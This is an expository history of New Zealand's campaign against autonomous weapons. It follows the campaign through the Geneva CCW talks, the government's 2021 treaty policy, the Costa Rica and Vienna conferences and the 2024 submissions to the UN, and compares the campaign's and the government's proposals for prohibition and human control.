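# The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in International Forums, 2013 to 2026

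## The campaign, the Geneva talks and New Zealand's first policy, 2013 to 2021

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban on autonomous weapon systems in New Zealand law and by international treaty. (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand.) Once activated, these weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets from sensor data without further human action. The campaign began in April 2013 as the national arm of an international coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. Since then it has pressed successive New Zealand governments to argue for a treaty wherever states discuss one, mainly at United Nations meetings in Geneva and, from 2023, at the General Assembly in New York.

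It is hard to define exactly which weapons count as killer robots. An armed South Korean robot in the Korean demilitarised zone can detect people three kilometres away, according to Newshub's *Winston Peters called upon to lead war against killer robots* (2019). Yet South Korea maintains that it has no lethal autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch recorded in a 2020 survey of national positions. Ron Mark, New Zealand's defence minister in 2019, wondered whether the term might cover pest-control devices already on sale in the country. Campaigners emphasise what they call meaningful human control, which means that a person who understands the system and the situation decides whether to use force.

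Peace Movement Aotearoa, a national network of peace groups that dates from 1981, coordinates the New Zealand campaign. Its release of 24 April 2013, *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, announced the launch of the national campaign the day after the global campaign launched in London. Five organisations, including Peace Movement Aotearoa, supported the national campaign at the start. By August 2020 there were ten, most of them church, peace and human rights groups, though the Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand had also joined. The global campaign grew much faster, from 22 organisations in 10 countries to more than 160 in 65. Peace Movement Aotearoa describes itself as a founding member of the global campaign, but it had no seat on the nine-member steering committee.

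Since 2013, the campaign has wanted New Zealand to prohibit the development, production and use of killer robots at home and to support negotiations on an international treaty. It restated both aims in Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025). They follow the global campaign's launch text, in which the founders called for a ban through a treaty and national laws.

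Mary Wareham, a New Zealander at Human Rights Watch, was the global campaign's first coordinator. She had earlier coordinated New Zealand's campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Much of the published account of New Zealand's conduct in Geneva comes from her or the national campaign, so judgments in it such as "meek" and "weak" represent one side of the argument. Its direct quotations from ministers and diplomats are better evidence.

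### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Campaigners especially liked the precedent its members set in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. In November 2013 the member states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal meetings of experts began in May 2014. In 2016 they formalised the talks by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts. The Group meets twice a year and brings together member states, observers and civil society, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT).

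CCW meetings decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty proposal by objecting. States that want some result therefore have to write a text that the most reluctant among them will accept. By 2020 Russia held that existing law fully covered highly autonomous weapons, and the United States called a treaty "premature".

Some objections were about procedure. Russia stayed away from the Group's September 2020 meeting, which was partly online, and afterwards insisted that the meeting had "no official status". Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the dispute helped force a last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November. The members did not settle a new programme of work until April 2021.

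In the General Assembly, by contrast, a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of a few states. Disarmament resolutions are voted on first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. They do not oblige states to give up a weapon, but they can commission a report or open negotiations, and states negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban treaty through the Assembly. In November 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) named the Assembly as one alternative to the CCW, though it preferred a stand-alone process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The drawback of both routes is that the states that would have blocked a treaty in Geneva can decline to join it.

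Because the Geneva talks worked by consensus, New Zealand could not secure a treaty there against Russian or American opposition. The New Zealand campaign therefore had a more modest target: getting the government to say at the talks that it wanted a treaty, which it did not do for most of the decade.

### The minister's letter

The campaign wrote to the foreign minister, Murray McCully, on 23 May 2013, a month after its launch. It timed the letter to come just before the UN Human Rights Council considered a report on lethal autonomous robots by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. According to Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council* (2013), the campaign asked the government to publish a policy and to endorse Heyns's four recommendations.

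McCully replied on 12 July that New Zealand had no firm policy yet but that the issue merited further consideration. He wrote that New Zealand would keep taking part in international forums and would "develop national policy in this area", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in*.

McCully's promise was weak. He set no deadline, did not say what the policy would contain and did not mention a treaty. But because the promise was in writing, campaigners could judge the government against it for the next seven years without first having to persuade anyone that a ban was right. They cited the letter in 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2020.

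In August 2015 McCully told the *Otago Daily Times* that New Zealand would form a position "in concert with other governments" once the weapons' impact was clearer and it was possible to distinguish automated weapons from autonomous ones. This could be read to mean that New Zealand would wait for other countries to write their policies before writing its own.

### Statements timed to meetings, 2014 to 2020

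As the first experts' meeting opened on 13 May 2014, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots issued *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014), most of it the global campaign's text. It asked states to commit to drafting new international law. It used other countries' positions gently, noting that all 44 governments that had spoken publicly had expressed interest and concern, and that none had opposed holding the talks. A day later, the campaign published an update from the meeting (Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014). In it, the head of the UN's Geneva office urged delegates to take "bold action". New Zealand's statement appeared directly below, with the diplomat Joseph Ballard asking the meeting to consider what role humans need to play in decisions to use lethal force. The campaign added no criticism. New Zealand had at least taken part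 and named human control as a subject for further work.

At the second meeting, in April 2015, the delegation said it was in "listening mode". Wareham was scathing in Human Rights Watch's *New Zealand sits out killer robots debate* (2015), writing that among countries with a similar disarmament record, perhaps only Belgium had been as quiet. She also offered practical explanations. The government had abolished the post of disarmament minister in 2011 and brought the disarmament ambassador home, which left a single diplomat in Geneva. When RNZ put her complaint to McCully's office for *Activist disappointed by stance on killer robots* (2015), a spokesperson repeated that New Zealand would wait for other governments before settling its policy.

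Scoop's *Killer robots* carried the campaign's statement of 27 August 2018, the day the sixth CCW meeting began, under a heading that asked whether New Zealand would "step up this week". The campaign wanted the delegation to announce full support for treaty negotiations in 2019, and it wanted a national policy leading to legislation. It pointed out that Austria and others had already proposed such negotiations, and that the European Parliament had recommended that European states work towards a ban. Belgium's parliament had told its government to do so and to keep the weapons out of the Belgian army. Belgium, like New Zealand, had been silent in 2015, but the campaign could now cite it as an example for New Zealand to follow.

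The campaign also compared New Zealand with its past, when it had helped negotiate the cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties. It quoted Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern, who had revived the disarmament portfolio that February so that New Zealand's voice would be heard.

Pressure grew in 2019, some of it from outside the campaign. In March, artificial intelligence researchers wrote an open letter to Winston Peters, the new disarmament minister, asking for "a clear stand against weaponizing AI". *LAWS = Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), by one of the signatories, reproduces the letter. By then 28 countries supported a ban. Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that New Zealand had not commented on a formal proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a treaty. New Zealand's delegates had told a Geneva meeting that such weapons could be developed and used if they passed a legal review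 and their users obeyed the law.

Peters took the same position in a reply to the campaign that April: "our view is that international law already sets limits". Ministry officials went a little further at a select committee briefing on 2 May. RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019) reports that they told MPs the law already banned these weapons implicitly and New Zealand was working to make the ban explicit, but states could not agree on definitions. Newshub also reported that, for tactical reasons, the ministry did not want to push hard for a ban until more countries supported one. If so, the ministry was waiting for more support rather than opposing a treaty, though the two positions looked much alike in Geneva.

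The August 2020 statement used the same method with better data. Human Rights Watch had just published its review of the 97 countries that had stated a view, and Peace Movement Aotearoa responded within a day. Thirty states explicitly sought a ban, but New Zealand did not. It had attended all eight CCW meetings since 2014 without voicing support for the states that wanted new law. With an election coming, the campaign turned its two aims into questions for voters to ask the parties.

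The list of thirty countries was less awkward for the government than its length suggests, because it left out Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, the countries New Zealand's forces work with most closely. It included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, but also Egypt, Pakistan, Venezuela and, for a ban on use only, China. The evidence was also somewhat circular, since Wareham wrote the review while coordinating the global campaign, and its entry on New Zealand rests largely on the sentence Peters had sent to the national campaign.

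### The policy of November 2021

The government changed its position after the October 2020 election, when Peters's party lost its seats and Phil Twyford of the Labour Party took over the disarmament portfolio. On 10 December 2020, the campaign launched a petition asking Parliament to ban autonomous weapons in New Zealand and to urge the government to support treaty negotiations. Twyford held a symposium in April 2021 and a public dialogue at Parliament in August, with speakers from the New Zealand Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Tech New Zealand's *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* (2021) advertised a June event at which the ministry official in charge of the subject was to discuss the policy with the technology industry.

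The ministry also commissioned a survey of 2,000 people by the polling company Colmar Brunton, in which 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every demographic group, though women (81%) were more likely than men (62%) to be opposed.

A Cabinet committee chaired by Ardern adopted the policy on 16 November 2021. New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the published minute, sets out its terms. New Zealand would advocate a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. It would seek an express prohibition on systems too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal or ethical requirements, and controls on the rest to keep enough human oversight. Diplomats call this combination of ban and regulation a two-tier approach. New Zealand would also press for a stronger mandate for the Group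 of Governmental Experts that December, stay open to other forums, and try to lead a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups.

Ministers also hedged. They agreed to support guidelines and declarations as interim steps, and noted that some autonomous weapons offered military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. One reason they gave for having rules was to realise those benefits, whereas the campaign had argued for a ban on moral grounds since 2013.

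Twyford announced the policy on 30 November. In a statement carried by Inside Government, he said it was consistent with New Zealand's defence interests, including "interoperability with key defence partners", meaning that its forces can operate alongside theirs. He thanked the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for its "tireless work" but did not single out the New Zealand branch.

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded the same day with *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*. Its coordinator, Edwina Hughes, said she was impressed by the work done to get agreement across government and the technology industry, but she raised three objections. The policy contained no prohibition on systems that target people, which the campaign considered central to the ethical case. It also contained nothing on national legislation, although New Zealand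 could pass a law without waiting for other states. The interim measures worried her because states that wanted the weapons could use voluntary guidelines to delay a treaty. The campaign asked New Zealand to join others in proposing a negotiating mandate at the CCW meetings in December.

The select committee that considered the petition reported in late 2022 that national legislation should accompany the international work, but it did not fully support the request, and the gap in national law remained. By then the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots regarded the CCW as "clearly going nowhere".

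### How much the campaign had to do with it

Human Rights Watch wrote that the decision came "after eight years of pressure" from the New Zealand campaign, and Stop Killer Robots applauded the campaigners' long-standing efforts in *New Zealand to push for new international law*. Both organisations had worked for the result, and the dates alone don't show that the campaign caused the decision. Still, it is reasonable to think the campaign had influence. It secured the first written commitment to a policy and kept citing that commitment when few others in New Zealand were paying attention. The government eventually adopted the second of the campaign's two aims, and the minister thanked the coalition to which the campaign belonged.

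The timing better supports another explanation, the change of minister. Twyford produced a policy in about a year, after seven years of letters and statements under McCully and then Peters had produced none. Human Rights Watch itself credited him with driving the process. By May 2021, four months before the campaign presented its petition to Parliament, he had publicly committed to a binding instrument, as quoted in The Strategist's *Should Australia be LAWSless*. The petition's presentation therefore cannot have caused his commitment, though its launch the previous December, or the years of argument before that, may have helped. Twyford could also point to the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had voiced similar concerns and carried more weight with diplomats than a national coalition.

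The survey gave ministers evidence that the policy would be popular, but without an earlier poll for comparison, nobody can tell whether the campaign had changed any minds. The campaign's influence is also hard to separate from that of the experts and companies that pressed the government alongside it. For example, the AI Forum urged a policy review in 2018 as an industry voice, and in 2020 it was on the campaign's list of supporters.

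The government supported a treaty but left out a national ban, which the campaign had sought for just as long. A ban would have bound New Zealand's own forces at once, whatever Australia and the United States chose to do, while support for a treaty would not restrict them until other states agreed to one. In August 2021 three University of Canterbury academics, Jeremy Moses, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath, had predicted in RNZ's *NZ could take a global lead in controlling the development of killer* (2021) that defence ties and the technology industry would hold Twyford back, and that public opinion would not be enough to overcome them. They underestimated how soon he would get a policy, but his announcement presented both defence ties and the technology industry as interests that the policy protected.

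## The Costa Rica conference and the first General Assembly resolution, 2023

When New Zealand adopted its treaty policy, the Geneva talks had little chance of producing a treaty. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wrote that a few military powers, notably Russia, had repeatedly blocked proposals to start negotiations since 2021. The CCW's members had last agreed on anything of substance in 2019, when they adopted guiding principles. In 2022, Russia's insistence that the Group of Governmental Experts hold its first session informally prevented any substantial discussion, according to Varella's *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (2023).

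Supporters of a treaty also complained that many countries did not belong to the CCW. It had 126 parties, most of them in the global North, while every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly. Docherty and Wareham argued that voting was faster. By their count, like-minded states had needed 15 months or less to negotiate each of the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

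States took their first collective step outside the CCW on 21 October 2022, when Austria read the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. New Zealand had signed it, as had Australia and Canada. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* acknowledged that the signatories did not agree on what kind of rules they wanted, but the global campaign was pleased that they had broken out of the fixed groups of the Geneva talks.

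New Zealand's own speech that day, which its foreign ministry published as *United Nations General Assembly*, was more definite. Nicholas Clutterbuck, a policy adviser, called new binding rules "one of the most pressing items on the disarmament agenda" and criticised "the efforts of a few" to hold up the CCW. He said New Zealand had sponsored work by the UN's disarmament research institute to identify points states already agreed on. He still looked to the CCW's members to turn those points into a formal result.

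### The conference and the Belén Communiqué

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica's government and a local non-governmental organisation, FUNPADEM, held a conference near San José on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. It was the first regional meeting of governments on the subject. The UN's disarmament chief and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke in favour of a treaty.

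New Zealand was one of 13 observer states from outside the region. Austria and Ireland also observed, but so did Russia and the United States, so attendance alone did not show support for a treaty. No New Zealand statement to the conference appears to have been published.

The Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué, named after the conference site, La Ribera de Belén. They pledged to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. According to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*, they also pledged to work towards common positions, keep cooperating with civil society, academics and international organisations, and continue their own discussions to develop recommendations for the CCW and other forums. They described meaningful human control as "paramount"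 and invoked the Martens Clause, a rule in the law of armed conflict based on humanity and the public conscience.

The communiqué is a political promise with no deadline, and the states did not say where the negotiations should take place. The British organisation Article 36 conceded in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) that the communiqué lacked a roadmap, but valued it for normalising political work outside the CCW and for bringing in Caribbean states that had no part in the Geneva talks.

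Accounts of the conference give different numbers of states, partly because some count those that attended and others count those that endorsed the communiqué. The New Zealand campaign listed 29 Latin American and Caribbean states as participants but said that 33 endorsed the communiqué. Docherty and Wareham wrote that "over 30" states, nearly every country in the region, had adopted it.

The figure of 33 may be a count of every country in the region. The agency that oversees the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone also has 33 members (OPANAL, 2026), and the four missing from the campaign's list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Either those four endorsed the text without attending, or some writers treated a regional communiqué as binding on every country in the region. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

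The communiqué was close to New Zealand's 2021 policy, which also sought a treaty combining prohibitions and regulations. It differed mainly in calling for urgent negotiation and in its standard of human control. The Latin American and Caribbean states used the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", whereas the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) called for "sufficient human control or oversight".

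### The campaigners in San José and Wellington

The global campaign held its own meeting in San José from 20 to 22 February, just before the governments met. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) reports that 68 campaigners from 29 countries attended. Separately, 29 states from the region attended the government conference. The theme of the campaign's meeting was "digital dehumanization", its term for reducing people to data points and then using the data to make decisions that harm them.

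Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part in the campaigners' meeting, wrote that the campaigners invited Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs to their closing session. Costa Rica in turn let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the government conference. At both meetings, Docherty presented the same research on where states could negotiate a treaty if they left the CCW.

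Kantack also said that the global campaign had at first sought to ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and had since added a ban on weapons that target people. The New Zealand campaign had found that second ban missing from the government's policy in 2021. Neither Kantack nor Human Rights Watch lists the campaigners' countries, so it is unclear whether anyone from the New Zealand campaign attended.

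The New Zealand campaign responded within days in a release published by Scoop, *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*. Most of the release covers the Costa Rica conference, quoting the communiqué, naming the participating states and repeating the global campaign's praise for the region's "political and moral leadership". The campaign hoped the conference would lead to faster diplomacy and then to negotiations, after what it called ten years of inaction by states. It mentioned New Zealand's attendance without praising or criticising it.

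The Group of Governmental Experts was due to meet in Geneva the following week, and the campaign asked which states would "have the courage" to join those from Latin America and the Caribbean. It turned to the New Zealand government only at the end, asking whether it would "finally act" on its 2021 policy.

The campaign asked a pointed question but did not explain what acting on the policy would involve. In November 2021 it had specifically asked for a joint proposal for a negotiating mandate. This time it could have asked New Zealand, for example, to endorse the communiqué's aims or to hold a similar conference for the Pacific. Without a specific request, it is hard to say whether the government did what the campaign wanted.

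"Finally" was also a little harsh, since New Zealand had joined the 70-state statement and sponsored the UN research in the meantime. But Cabinet had agreed that New Zealand would try to lead a coalition, and by early 2023 Austria and Costa Rica were leading instead.

### Geneva in March and May

The Group met from 6 to 10 March. Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported that Austria, Pakistan and the State of Palestine each proposed new legal rules. Opposition to such rules had not weakened. According to *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023), Israel argued that international humanitarian law does not require human control over weapons, and Canada backed an American-led proposal for voluntary guidelines. Acheson, who writes for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, cited the Costa Rica conference as proof that more was possible elsewhere.

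New Zealand had said little of note at an online consultation on 20 February, where it agreed with the chair that the Group should intensify its work. It was more forthright when the Group met again on 15 May. Its delegate, John Borrie (2023), said New Zealand wanted "guard rails on autonomous weapons" in place before the weapons spread. He called for "binding international prohibitions and regulation" and welcomed the emergence of the two-tier approach. He also warned that the Group's recent reports did not show even the progress it had made, and he urged members to agree on a substantive report that year.

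Borrie's speech is the closest thing to an answer to the question the campaign asked in February. New Zealand was now saying in Geneva that it wanted binding rules, which the campaign had urged it to do for most of the previous decade. There is no sign that the February release prompted the speech, which followed the policy Cabinet had already adopted.

Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, criticised the session's final report for doing little more than restating that countries must obey international humanitarian law, and for hedging its recommendations with phrases such as "when necessary". Acheson concluded that supporters of a treaty should leave the CCW. The usual objection is that a treaty needs the countries developing the weapons. Acheson replied that most earlier disarmament treaties had come from governments worried about human suffering, working with civil society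 and the Red Cross, and that those treaties had still affected how weapons were developed and used.

Also in May, the New Zealand campaign signed an interfaith statement with a similar complaint. Members of several faiths had formed a group at the meeting in Costa Rica, which issued the statement, and the World Council of Churches published it. The group noted that a large majority of states in the CCW favoured a binding instrument, yet ten years of work there had brought "little practical progress". It urged UN member states to outlaw any autonomous weapon that attacks people or that its users cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

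Six of the 15 organisations that endorsed the statement were from New Zealand, a large share for a small country. Support was somewhat narrower than this number suggests, because one of the six was the campaign itself and another was its coordinator, Peace Movement Aotearoa. The other four were Christian groups, including a Presbyterian church in Wellington. The statement contained no specific request to the New Zealand government.

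### Resolution 78/241

The Costa Rica conference led fairly directly to action at the General Assembly. In September 2023 Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André, announced that his country would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, in line with the Belén Communiqué (André, 2023, *Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General*). On 5 October the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly appealed for a treaty by 2026.

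The UN General Assembly then adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the problems the weapons raise, ways to address them and "the role of humans in the use of force". It also asked him to invite views from civil society, scientists, industry and international organisations, and to report to the Assembly's next session, where the weapons would have their own agenda item.

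The resolution's requests were modest. It did not call for negotiations or a legally binding instrument, and it did not include the phrase "meaningful human control". The Assembly praised the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Group of Governmental Experts and acknowledged that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the resolution in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) but said that it did not go far enough. The resolution still brought the subject to the Assembly and invited groups such as the New Zealand campaign to send their views to the UN.

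The mild wording probably helped to win votes. The First Committee adopted the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the Assembly's own record. Ten fewer states voted in December, which probably explains most of the drop in support.

Human Rights Watch listed Belarus, India, Mali and Russia as the four opponents. China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye were among the states that abstained. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, although it resisted a treaty.

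Talks also continued in Geneva, where the CCW's members agreed on 17 November that the Group would meet for up to 20 days over 2024 and 2025. It was to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Members could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain without agreeing to negotiate one.

Austria put forward the resolution with 42 co-sponsors, including New Zealand, Fiji and Kiribati. New Zealand's closest military partners, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, did not sponsor it. New Zealand went only slightly further than they did, since the resolution did not restrict any country's weapons and several NATO members, including Germany and the Netherlands, also sponsored it.

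In its 2024 submission, the ministry explained that it still found the Group useful for sharing expertise but wanted a "broader and more inclusive discussion" in the Assembly, where membership is universal. It argued that strengthening international rules in an inclusive way protects smaller states. It also said New Zealand had been pleased to take part in several of the regional and international events, which it credited with building momentum towards binding action.

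There is no known record of the New Zealand campaign asking the government to sponsor or vote for the resolution. The campaign may have done so privately, or on Facebook, where Peace Movement Aotearoa posted some of its material. On the available evidence, New Zealand more likely sponsored the resolution because ministers had agreed in the 2021 policy to stay open to forums other than the CCW, and because the country had already joined the Austrian initiative in 2022. Any influence the campaign had on the decision was probably indirect, through its earlier work for the 2021 policy.

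## The Vienna conference and two submissions to the UN, 2024

By the time the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 in December 2023, New Zealand had a new coalition government led by the National Party. It appointed no disarmament minister, and Todd McClay, an associate foreign minister, took on the subject. Pennington (2025), reporting for RNZ, noted that this was the second time a National-led government had downgraded the portfolio. The new ministers reconfirmed the treaty policy in January 2024, although it was largely the work of a Labour minister, Phil Twyford.

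Nicholas Clutterbuck, by then New Zealand's deputy disarmament representative in Geneva, told the Group of Governmental Experts about the decision at its first meeting of the year. His speech appears in MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He said New Zealand still wanted a two-tier approach and thought it would give the Group "a head start" on its new mandate. He added that voluntary initiatives had a role but were no substitute for new rules.

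### The American declaration

Early in 2024 New Zealand had endorsed one of those initiatives, the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Governments that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also agree to train personnel to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, and to build in safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

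The declaration doesn't prohibit any weapon or create new legal obligations. But endorsing it entails work inside military organisations as well as political support, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the American military academy.

New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) regards such initiatives as "interim measures on the path towards specific legally binding rules". The endorsing governments promised to keep talking to each other and not to prejudice discussions elsewhere, but did not promise to work for a treaty.

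Defence ties probably influenced the decision. NZDF's *Briefings to the Minister of Defence*, a list the Minister released, includes a 26 January 2024 paper with recommendations on international initiatives for responsible military AI. This may well be the January briefing described in RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024). In that briefing, officials told ministers that New Zealand needed to keep access to technology relevant to national security and "interoperability with security partners", provided that humans oversaw its use.

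According to Pennington, New Zealand did not endorse the calls for action from two Netherlands-led summits on military AI in 2023 and 2024, although its Five Eyes intelligence partners did. The government said that such initiatives had multiplied and that it was concentrating on the UN and the American declaration.

### The conference in Vienna

On 29 and 30 April 2024, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna that was much larger than Costa Rica's. Austria counted over 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states, and called it the largest global gathering on autonomous weapons so far. Sixty of those present were from the global campaign, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said this was the "Oppenheimer moment" of his generation, referring to the physicist who led the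 development of the atomic bomb. He said humanity was at a crossroads and "must not miss the right turn".

Most speakers seemed to want a binding treaty negotiated outside the CCW, preferably through the General Assembly, according to Arms Control Today's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, called the CCW "a dead end" because Russia or another state could block any meaningful measure. The United States maintained that the weapons had legitimate battlefield uses if armed forces operated them lawfully and within a responsible chain of command.

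Austria ended the conference with a chair's summary, which a host writes on its own responsibility. According to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*, the summary stressed that action was urgent and showed where states' views had converged, and Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary's key points. Austria wrote that "human control must prevail in the use of force" and called the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue".

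Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists New Zealand as a speaker. Its delegate borrowed Schallenberg's image, hoping that the international community would "take the right turn at this crossroads", RNZ reported. New Zealand also endorsed the chair's summary, as ministry official Jikita de Schot announced at the Group's second meeting of 2024 (MFAT, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems – General statement*). In the same speech, she described the prohibition New Zealand wanted without mentioning weapons that target people, so the endorsement had evidently not changed the policy.

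There is no published evidence that the New Zealand campaign attended the conference or lobbied the government about it. The global campaign, Article 36 and Amnesty International spoke, but no New Zealand organisation is on the speakers' list. The global campaign did not name its 60 participants. The New Zealand campaign did not mention Vienna in the submission it sent to the UN less than four weeks later.

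### What to prohibit

Peace Movement Aotearoa and the New Zealand campaign made that submission in response to the Secretary-General's request for views under resolution 78/241. They dated it 25 May 2024, the last day for inclusion in his report, and the UN General Assembly later published it in full. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade also made a submission by that deadline. Neither submission was a reply to the other. Ministers had reconfirmed the government's policy in January, so the campaign's submission cannot have influenced it.

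In their submissions, the campaign and the government both wanted a binding instrument that combined prohibitions with regulations, and neither wanted to tie it to particular technologies, which would soon become outdated. They differed most on which weapons to prohibit.

The campaign held that the starting point had to be a ban on systems "designed or used to target human beings". It acknowledged that most work on the subject had focused on meaningful human control, but saw such control as largely a practical and legal way to hold someone accountable. In its view, the underlying ethical imperative was to stop machines from using sensors and code to attack people. It argued that human rights law and the law of armed conflict both rest on respect for human life and dignity, and that autonomous weapons threatened that respect.

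The ministry instead started from the law of armed conflict, which diplomats call international humanitarian law. It sought a ban on systems that "cannot comply" with that law "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements". A system might be unable to comply, for example, because its users cannot predict or control it. The ministry's legal reasoning was more detailed than the campaign's. Soldiers must weigh the civilian harm an attack may cause against its expected military advantage, and the ministry doubted that anyone could reduce this judgment to code. It also asked who would be legally accountable when a system's actions broke the law.

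Read literally, the word "and" means the ban would cover only systems that failed both tests. Cabinet's 2021 policy had referred to legal or ethical requirements, so failing either would have been enough. The officials who drafted the submission may not have intended the change. But later that year, de Schot described the ban to the Group as covering systems that could not comply with the law, and did not mention ethics.

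The government gave two reasons for rejecting a "blanket ban": some autonomous weapons might offer legitimate military benefits, and a complete ban would not gain broad support. Neither reason directly answers the campaign's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the rest. However, the campaign had left some room for confusion by describing its long-standing aim, in the same submission, as a treaty "to prohibit autonomy in weapon systems".

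### A sentry gun

In a hypothetical case, a gun guards a fenced military base in wartime and fires at anyone its sensors detect inside the fence at night. The soldiers who set it up know where and when it will fire, can switch it off, and have good reason to think that no civilians will get in.

The campaign would prohibit this gun however well it worked, because its purpose is to attack people.

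The government's position is harder to apply. Users can predict and control the gun's effects, so it differs from the unlawful weapon described in the ministry's submission. But the ministry also said that a combatant can very quickly become *hors de combat* (out of the fight through injury or surrender), and that recognising this takes "detailed qualitative and contextual judgement". If the gun would keep firing at an intruder who had raised his hands, it could not comply with the law, and New Zealand would want it banned. If an operator were watching and could stop it in time, New Zealand would probably want it regulated.

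On the ethical test, the ministry noted that people disagree about replacing human decisions with algorithms, and it listed human dignity, "including of the combatant", among the outstanding questions. It also cited the government's own 2021 survey, in which one of the main concerns was that the weapons crossed a moral line. But it did not say whether a lawful weapon could still fail the ethical test, so two officials could apply the policy to the same weapon and reach different conclusions.

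The campaign's rule is clearer, but it would ban the gun even if the gun made fewer mistakes than a frightened sentry. Some governments told the Secretary-General that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by being more precise and could avoid errors caused by an operator's mental state. The campaign's submission did not address this argument. The campaign's ethical objection does not depend on error rates, but many governments would want to know why a more accurate weapon should be illegal.

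The two proposals are closer on weapons that attack only objects. The government would ban outright a system that searches for tanks over a wide area if its users cannot tell what it will hit. Under the campaign's proposal, people who used such a system would break the rules on human control, because they could not properly understand the system or assess the situation.

New Zealand had little equipment at stake in this disagreement. According to the NZDF (2025), the only autonomous weapon New Zealand's forces used was the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that some navy ships have carried for decades for close defence. Neither proposal would prohibit using the Phalanx to shoot down missiles. The government was more likely concerned about weapons that New Zealand and its partners might want to use in future.

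### Human control and AI that suggests targets

The campaign held that meaningful human control required operators to understand the system and its setting and to make "mindful firing decisions rather than assuming the technology is accurate". The government asked for "sufficient human control or oversight" throughout a weapon's life. Oversight could mean only that a person supervises a machine and steps in when something goes wrong, which is a lower standard than the campaign's. The ministry noted that diplomats had debated "sufficient" control, "meaningful" control and "appropriate human judgement" without settling the question. It wanted that work to speed up but did not choose between the terms.

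The campaign and the government were closer on legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful. The ministry called them necessary but insufficient, because states have no common standards for them and do not have to share the results. The campaign wanted states to be transparent about their assessments.

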